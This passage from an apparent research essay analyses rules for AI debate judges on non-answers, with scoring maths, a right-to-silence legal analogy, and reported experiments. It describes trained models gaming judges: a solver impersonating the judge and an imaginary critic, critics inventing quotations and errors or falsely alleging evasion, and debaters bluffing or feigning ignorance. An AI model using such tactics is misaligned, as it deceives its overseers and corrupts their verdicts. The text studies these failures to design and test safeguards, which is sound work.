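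Neither model clearly learned its role. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover mostly lost reward and barely changed its behaviour. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims were mostly unrelated to the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every step, even though it had the passage.

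Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty in theory may not teach it in practice. They don't think their results refute the method, and their experiment has several limitations. The models were small, the debates were short, and the researchers didn't test obfuscated arguments. They also trained the estimator on the correct answers to smaller claims, which a developer wouldn't have in a debate about something nobody can check.

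The estimates near 50% show that a debater can also evade a question by giving a number. A debater that always answers 50% may know nothing, may not have learned to use what it knows, or may be evading. If a rule accepts probabilities as answers, judges still need a way to tell these cases apart.

### Safeguards for honest uncertainty

A rule can have the judge ask the debater for a probability, require a reason for not knowing, or put the same question to a fresh copy of the debater.

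**Scoring a stated probability.** A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives a forecaster its best expected score for stating its real belief. Suppose a debater is 60% sure that uneven density makes no difference. If it says 60%, its expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it says 95%, the expected penalty rises to 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36. The debater therefore does better by admitting its doubt.

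Barnes and Christiano score debaters' probability estimates by how strongly the outcome favours one estimate over the other. They consider a claim with a 98% chance of being true, where an honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the claim is true, the outcome favours the dishonest debater by only 1.02 to 1. If the claim is false, it favours the honest debater by 200 to 1, which is enough to make honesty the better policy. Simply rewarding the debater whose estimate was closer to the outcome wouldn't work, because the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time.

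Both methods need somebody to find out eventually whether the claim was true. If the developer scores answers against the judge's opinion instead, debaters will learn to predict the judge. The verdict can also outweigh the Brier score. A debater who knows the answer but says 50% takes a Brier penalty of 0.25. If giving the true answer would lower its verdict score by 0.5, it does better to feign ignorance. The developer would have to more than double the weight of the Brier score to change that.

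A debater who claims not to know has to complete the sentence "I don't know because…", as in the protocol for questioning. If the reason is a missing fact, such as the size of the bubble, the opponent can supply it and ask again.

This safeguard is less reliable when the debater's doubt comes from experience that it can't put into words. Barnes and Christiano give the example of an expert who has solved many physics problems and feels that an argument takes an awkward approach. The expert may be right but have no explanation that a layperson could check. A rule that accepts only clear reasons would punish a debater in this position, and a dishonest debater could satisfy the rule by inventing a clear reason.

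The developer can put the same question to several copies of the debater that haven't seen the debate and have nothing to gain from the answer. Their answers show what the model knows, whereas the copies in cross-examination show what it meant by an earlier statement. If nearly all the fresh copies give the same answer, the debater could probably have given it too. If their answers differ, the debater probably doesn't know.

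*CalibraRL* (2026) uses a similar comparison to train models that answer questions from retrieved documents. When a model says "I don't know", the method uses the model's other attempts at the same question to judge that response. If most of the attempts that gave an answer were right, the model probably didn't need to abstain. This check requires known answers, which a developer could have for practice debates but not for real ones.

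Without known answers, the developer has to rely on whether the copies agree. In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but also right answers from 71% to 61%. Roughly a third of the answers it withheld would have been right, so disagreement is good but imperfect evidence of ignorance. About 13% of the answers it still gave were wrong, even though its two answers were consistent.

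The copies need the same documents as the debater, and the question shouldn't reveal which answer would help which side. Even then, a model trained in many debates might recognise a typical debate question and pretend not to know there too. Mixing the question in with ordinary ones would make that harder.

The best safeguard depends on why the debater can't answer.

| Situation | Most useful safeguard | Remaining problem |
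|---|---|---|
| It lacks a fact, such as the bubble's size | Require a reason, then supply the fact | The fact may not be available |
| It leans towards an answer but isn't sure | Score a stated probability | Somebody must eventually learn the truth |
| It says it doesn't know something it probably does | Ask fresh copies | They may share a mistake or also feign ignorance |
| It knows an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake | Let it give probabilities for the steps | Some correct arguments will lose |

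A rule-writer can combine these safeguards. For example, a debater who gives a reason and a probability could avoid any penalty unless nearly all fresh copies of it give the same answer. The developer could run that check on a random sample of debates to limit the compute needed.

### Debaters assigned a side they do not believe

These safeguards assume that a debater wants to defend what it believes. In many experiments, including the 2019 physics debates and the story debates, researchers assigned one debater the wrong answer. If the opponent asked that debater how likely its answer was to be right, an honest reply would be "very unlikely", which would end the debate. A penalty for refusing would teach it to bluff. A fresh copy of the debater would often contradict it, but that would only show that the debater was playing its assigned part.

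A debater can also doubt an assigned answer that is right. Suppose researchers tell a model to argue that the water level stays the same, but the model believes it rises. It might be unable to explain a step in its argument, and the judge could mistake this for evidence that the argument is wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. The researchers used AI judges and couldn't measure whether they reached the right answers, but the result suggests that a debater's beliefs can affect its performance whichever side is right.

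Assigned sides also make it harder to measure what a non-answer means. A debater assigned the wrong answer often knows it is wrong and has a reason to dodge, while a debater who chose a wrong answer may sincerely believe it and answer every question with confidence. The likelihood ratio for a non-answer, if measured in debates with assigned sides, could therefore be too high for debates where debaters choose their own answers.

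Letting debaters choose their side, as in Irving and colleagues' original design, avoids a conflict between what they believe and what they have to argue. If an experiment has to assign sides, the researchers can ask each model how likely the claim is to be true before telling it which side to argue, and score that forecast separately from the debate. Opponents can still ask an assigned debater what it means by a term such as "displacement" or which passage supports its claim, because it can answer without saying what it believes.

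## How debaters would exploit the rule, and how to test it

Debaters who know that a judge counts non-answers against them can avoid the penalty by making up an answer. Their opponents can ask questions that are impossible to answer, or complain of evasion after receiving a good reply. Debaters who have never faced the rule may do none of this, so a developer also has to test debaters trained under it.

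### Bluffing and the reversed ratio

The debaters in the earlier example fail to answer 60% of the time when they are wrong and 20% of the time when they are right, so a non-answer triples the odds that a debater is wrong. Suppose a developer then trains them under a rule that punishes non-answers. The wrong debaters learn to bluff and fail to answer only 10% of the time. The right ones still fail to answer 20% of the time, because they sometimes lack a fact and won't invent one.

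The likelihood ratio is now 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. If the judge starts from even odds, a debater who doesn't answer has only a 33% chance of being wrong, so a non-answer has become a sign of honesty. An answer now raises the chance that a debater is wrong from 50% to 53%, because 90% of wrong debaters and 80% of right ones give one.

A judge who kept using the old ratio would think a silent debater 75% likely to be wrong. The judge's average Brier penalty for silent debaters would be 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 for a judge who ignored non-answers and stayed at 50%. If every non-answer meant a default loss, two honest debaters would lose for each dishonest one.

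The rule might still be worth having, because a false answer gives the opponent something to disprove and a dodge doesn't. Suppose a judge assesses 100 wrong debaters and 100 right ones separately. The judge catches some false answers, believes the rest, and never mistakes a true answer for a false one. Without the rule, wrong debaters dodge 60% of the time, and the judge guesses about anyone who doesn't answer. The table shows how often the judge would be right.

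| False answers caught | No rule | Rule, judge keeps the old ratio | Rule, judge uses the new ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 54% | 59% |
| 50% | 70% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 90% | 78% | 85.5% | 90.5% |

On these assumptions, the rule helps a judge who has up-to-date figures and catches more than 40% of false answers. A judge who relies on the old ratio has to catch more than 60% for the rule to help. The rule therefore suits questions on which a bluff is easy to expose, such as whether a story contains a particular sentence. It works poorly for questions about obscure facts, where debaters gain the most by guessing.

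A penalty can also hide a problem without reducing it, so a fall in non-answers after training doesn't show that debaters have become more forthcoming.

### The case for a right to silence

If punishing silence leads debaters to bluff, a judge might get more reliable answers by leaving silence unpunished. Seidmann and Stein (2000) make this argument about criminal suspects in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*. They use game theory to argue that the right protects innocent suspects who tell the truth but can't prove it, although many people assume it helps only the guilty because innocent suspects want to explain themselves.

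The argument goes as follows:

1. If a jury may hold silence against a guilty suspect, the suspect has a reason to lie whenever the lie seems unlikely to be exposed.
2. Jurors know this, so they give less weight to any story that nobody can confirm.
3. Some innocent suspects have true stories that nobody can confirm, and jurors now doubt them too.
4. If the jury may not hold silence against anyone, many guilty suspects prefer it to a lie that the prosecution might expose and use as evidence.
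5. Fewer of the remaining stories are lies, so jurors can give an innocent suspect's story more weight.

For example, suppose that 50 innocent suspects tell true stories that they can't confirm. Without a right to silence, all 100 guilty suspects lie, and the police expose 40 of them. The jury then hears 110 unconfirmed stories, 60 of them (55%) from guilty suspects. With a right to silence, 70 of the guilty suspects stay silent and 30 lie, and the police expose 12 of the liars. The jury then hears 68 unconfirmed stories, 18 of them (26%) from guilty suspects.

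The benefit depends on the jury not treating silence as evidence of guilt. In this example, every silent suspect is guilty, but if the jury inferred guilt from silence, they would go back to lying. Seidmann and Stein tie the right to silence to the rule that prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which gives a silent suspect a real chance of acquittal. A debate judge usually applies no such standard and must decide which answer is more likely to be correct. A dishonest debater would choose silence over a bluff only if silence left it with a reasonable chance of winning.

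Critics question whether suspects behave this way. Bibas, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, objects that Seidmann and Stein dismiss real suspects' behaviour as irrational. Seidmann and Stein themselves acknowledge that only between 9.5% and 20.88% of suspects invoke the right to silence. This is a serious objection to a theory about people in police stations, but it may matter less for AI debaters. Training favours whatever wins, so a debater that gained by staying silent could learn to do so.

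In Leshem's model, the right to silence helps innocent suspects directly by giving them a safer alternative to speaking. An honest debater might value that alternative too if its opponent is good at twisting hedged answers. Mialon (2005), in *An economic theory of the Fifth Amendment*, finds that the right can improve welfare only if juries are unduly biased against defendants. The equivalent in debate would be a judge who reads too much into silence. A developer can measure that bias and perhaps correct it without banning the inference.

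There is some evidence from England, where the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 let courts draw inferences from silence that they previously could not. In a Home Office study, Bucke, Street and Brown (2000) compared police interviews before and after the change. The share of suspects who refused to answer any questions fell from 10% to 6%, but the share who confessed did not rise. The Act therefore seems to have got more suspects talking. These figures are what we would expect if guilty suspects had started to bluff, but also if innocent suspects had started to explain themselves.

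The formal model of interrogation in Seidmann's *The Effects of a Right to Silence* (2005) fits this pattern. In it, suspects know whether they are guilty but not what witnesses have told the police. A right to silence can reduce wrongful convictions, and may lower the overall conviction rate without changing the confession rate. Seidmann reports that the best data are inconsistent with competing models but not with this one.

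Rather than always punishing silence or always protecting it, a debate designer could have the judge count it against a debater only on questions where bluffs are easy to catch. The designer should announce this rule in advance, because a debater that expects the judge to penalize silence will bluff even if the judge would have ignored it.

### Questions designed to go unanswered

The debater asking the questions can exploit the rule too, most simply by asking many questions. If an honest debater has a 20% chance of failing to answer any given question, independently of the others, it has a 67% chance of missing at least one of five questions and an 89% chance of missing at least one of ten.

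If honest debaters miss 20% of questions and dishonest debaters dodge 60%, both will almost certainly miss at least one when there are enough questions. The likelihood ratio for "missed at least one question" falls from 3 with one question to about 1.5 with five and about 1.1 with ten. A judge who penalised any debater with an unanswered question would therefore learn less as the number of questions grew. Each question also uses up space that the honest debater needs for its own case.

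Limiting the number of questions would help, and so would counting their words against the questioner's allowance. The rule could also require the questioner to name, before seeing any replies, the one question on which a non-answer may count against the opponent. That would stop the questioner from asking ten questions and then complaining about whichever one got the weakest reply.

A dishonest debater might exploit the rule by asking questions that have no honest answer. For example, it might ask how many millimetres the ice cube will sink without giving the size of the bubble, or present an obfuscated argument with 1,024 claims and demand to know which one is false. The rules could guard against this by making the questioner submit its own answer privately before the opponent replies. If the questioner can't answer, the judge shouldn't penalise the opponent for failing to.

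The debater that made the obfuscated argument would not meet this requirement, because it doesn't know which claim is false either. A questioner could invent an answer, so a referee should check that the answer follows from information available to both sides. The requirement can't apply to questions about what the opponent meant, since only the opponent knows.

A debater can also falsely accuse its opponent of evasion. "My opponent still hasn't answered" is five words long, but the opponent may need fifty to quote the question, quote its reply and explain the connection. A judge who doesn't understand floating may not see that a reply about the weight of displaced water settles a question about the water level.

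Penalizing rejected accusations would make false ones less attractive. Suppose that an upheld accusation transfers 0.2 of the reward to the accuser, and that the judge wrongly upholds 30% of false accusations. With no penalty for rejected accusations, each false one gains the accuser 0.06 on average. With a penalty of 0.2, each false one loses the accuser 0.08 on average, while a true accusation that the judge upholds 80% of the time still gains 0.12. But with that penalty, a debater gains from accusing only if the judge is more likely than not to agree, so it would let some real evasions pass when they were hard to explain.

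### What critics learned in training

Critics do make false accusations when they can benefit from them. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained against a mathematics solver, for example, learned to attack sound solutions.

One model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not learn during the experiment and could solve only about 66% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below 66% and soon passed it. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison that rewarded the solver for matching them.

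| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critic's response | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak was really higher at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

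The larger difference was in how long the judge stayed reliable. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 70 of those and 15 of the 25 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and an MCC of 0.40. If the judge starts accepting nearly everything, with 74 right solutions and 23 wrong ones accepted, accuracy falls only to 76% but MCC falls to 0.17. MCC therefore shows earlier than accuracy does that a judge has stopped distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones.

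Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training, and the solver's accuracy eventually fell too, even as its reward rose. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. This stability matters because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

The solver trained without a critic learned to win by writing remarks in the voices of the judge and a nonexistent critic. Its wrong solution to the problem about the secretary's letters included an imaginary critic's admission that the critic could find no flaws. About 90% of solutions contained such impersonations by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A debater could try the same trick on a rule about non-answers by writing that the judge has found the debater's reply complete.

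Debate training removed the impersonations, but the critic began objecting to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem's numbers were real or complex, in addition to pointing out real gaps. These trivial objections sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. The critic also largely stopped conceding, whatever its instructions were. Once the solver was right about three quarters of the time, a critic that attacked every solution would have been attacking right answers about three quarters of the time.

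The standard judge could often see through this. In one problem, the solver had to find when three logarithmic expressions form a geometric sequence, and it gave both correct values. The critic claimed that the solver had contradicted itself over a special case, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

The researchers also tried a weakened judge, which had no hidden reasoning and had to respond in fewer than fifty words. The critic easily swayed it with invented quotations and other bluffs. A rebuttal from the solver made this judge more reliable, but the solver filled the rebuttal with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. A debater under a non-answer rule might similarly "quote" a refusal that its opponent never wrote. A program can catch this by comparing every quotation with the transcript.

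In early runs without a word limit, the solver's accuracy collapsed, Kenton and colleagues explain in an article about the study. Word limits restrained the critic, and all three limits led to similar peak accuracy, though at 150 words the critic used more emphatic language and occasionally dominated. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless restricted. They suggest that rules in the judge's prompt might help, but haven't tested this.

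They also don't require the critic to be honest. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the rest, so a lying critic is acceptable if the solver improves. When the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors throughout training, yet the solver's accuracy rose about as much as usual.

A penalty for non-answers makes lying critics a bigger problem. If the judge penalises the solver whenever it believes the critic's accusation, the solver may learn to pad its answers with replies to accusations it expects. A judge who believes false claims that the solver refused to answer is also no use to anyone who needs the verdict itself.

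A developer can't easily fix this by rewarding the critic for the truth. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the known answers. The critics learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suggest the judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent to learn from. Letting the judge avoid a verdict isn't an obvious remedy either, since early versions of the debate that allowed draws did no better than having no critic.

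Wells and others (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems, and Kenton and colleagues compare the two. The solver's accuracy rose in both, but in the experiment by Wells and others, critics increasingly misled the judge by claiming in strong language that sound solutions were incomplete or inadequate as proofs. A weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer format, the critic learned to agree at first and save its attack for the final turn.

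A rule about missing detail would also encourage critics to call arguments incomplete. A critic can say this about almost any argument, because there is always another step to spell out. The critic should therefore have to name the missing step and say how the answer would change without it.

### Judges who take a critic's word

Whether a false accusation succeeds depends on whether the judge checks it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied how judges use what a critic tells them. A strong model answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. A critic then agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also heard the first model defend its answer without a critic.

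The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, the CLARITY competition's metric, and measured how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Judge | Judges' checking, no critic | Judges' checking, with critic | Change in macro-F1 with critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | +15.7 |
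| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |

The critic helped the three judges that kept checking, mainly by stopping them from accepting wrong answers. The other two judges checked less when a critic was present and gained nothing measurable. But in those two cases the critic was no better than the judge at recognising right answers, and five pairs of models are too few to tell whether that mattered more than the reduced checking. Another AI model assessed how much the judges checked, and no person tested how reliable its assessments were.

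A judge can appear to check a claim without actually checking it. In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table in which the program handled zero as a special case, and dismissed the criticism with 99% confidence. The program had no such special case. A judge applying a non-answer rule should therefore have to quote the words that answer the question, or state that there are none, and a script should confirm that the quoted words appear in the transcript.

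Critics in this study rejected a correct answer in only about 1–2% of the puzzle debates and 3–11% of the programming debates. They endorsed wrong answers more often. They were free to agree and had not been trained against the judge, which probably explains much of the difference from Kenton and colleagues' critics. A developer who tests a rule only on untrained debaters could therefore greatly underestimate how often debaters will make false accusations.

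When these critics made a mistake, they could be hard to correct. One claimed that a puzzle answer contained an illegal 7. The other model quoted the line, which had a 6 in that position, but the critic repeated its claim. A judge shouldn't give an accusation of evasion more weight because a debater repeats it.

Elasky and colleagues also varied the judge's instructions, so their study is the closest of the three to a test of a judging rule. They originally told the judge to work through an example, treat the model's defence of its own answer as biased, mark an answer wrong only if a specific input made it fail, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. They then removed all four instructions and had judges assess the same transcripts again.

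With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, removing the instructions raised macro-F1 by about 8 points without a critic and made little difference with one. With gpt-oss-20B, removing them lowered the score by 2 to 7 points in every format. Formatting may explain part of that drop, since gpt-oss-20B also produced more verdicts that the researchers' program couldn't read.

The researchers removed the instructions because they suspected them of leading the judge to invent bugs. In one debate, both models correctly described how a program worked, but the judge made up a bug and ruled against the program, even though the line above the supposed bug prevented it. A judge told to find a counterexample may make one up, and a judge told to look for evasion might do the same. Developers should therefore test the exact wording of a rule on the judge that will apply it.

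### A test plan

None of these three studies compared debates with and without a penalty for non-answers. A developer could run that comparison, changing one thing at a time.

**Test questions should have known answers, and those answers should be checked.** Faulty answer keys are especially harmful in debate because critics gain by pointing out where the key conflicts with the question. Elasky and colleagues reviewed 1,140 tasks in a popular programming benchmark and found at least one flaw in 57% of them. One task asked for a list covering a range of dates, including both ends. The range 1 to 10 January should therefore give ten entries, but the official test required nine, so a debater who gave the right answer would have been marked wrong.

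**The test should include debaters who know the answer and debaters who don't.** For questions about a story, the developer can give some debaters the whole text and others a version without the key passage. The developer can then confirm that the second group can't answer by asking fresh copies of the model that have seen only the shortened version. Debaters should choose their own answers where possible, because those assigned a wrong answer have unusual reasons to dodge questions.

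The developer first has the judge assess the same finished transcripts with and without the rule, so any difference in the assessments comes from how the judge applies it. Next, the developer runs new debates in which the debaters know about the rule but have not been trained under it, to see how they respond.

**Sampling can reveal exploits before training.** Researchers at Arcadia Alignment imitate the pressure of training by generating many responses and keeping those that the judge scores highest. Suppose one reply in fifty is a bluff that the judge prefers to every honest reply. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 replies would raise the share of bluffs from 2% to 33%, so the developer would notice the problem before paying for a training run.

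Arcadia's fullest version of this method cost about $500 per question, with 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. The method also can't find tactics that the model almost never tries at first, such as the impersonations that became universal in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, so a rule that passes still needs a test with real training.

The developer trains several debaters with the rule and several without it, and measures them at several points in training on questions they haven't seen. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the solver at about 40%, so an early measurement could miss later tactics. The judge used in training should also judge the test debates, since the debaters will have adapted to its particular weaknesses.

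At each stage, the developer records the same measures:

| Measure | How to count it | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | Compare verdicts with the known answers, and report MCC as well | It is lower with the rule |
| Honest debaters penalised | Count penalties for debaters who lacked the information or had already answered | They make up a large or growing share |
| Bluffs | Count specific answers from debaters who didn't have the key passage | They increase after training |
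| Unfounded accusations | Have people who know the answer check a random sample of accusations | They increase after training |
| Likelihood ratio | Divide the non-answer rate of wrong debaters by that of right ones | It approaches 1 or falls below it |

The number of debates depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives

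n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

debates with the rule and the same number without it. Repeating the comparison after training brings the total to about 4,360. Using the same questions in both conditions can reduce this. With just under 1,000 problems, each judged in both formats, Elasky and colleagues estimated that they could detect differences of about 3 to 5 points in macro-F1.

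Those 4,360 debates don't remove the uncertainty from training itself. A thousand debates between debaters from one training run show precisely how that run turned out, but debaters from another run might have learned a different exploit. Kenton and colleagues ran three training runs without a critic and four with one. A developer testing a penalty should do at least as many runs with and without it, and report each run separately, because an average could hide a single run in which debaters learned to bluff.
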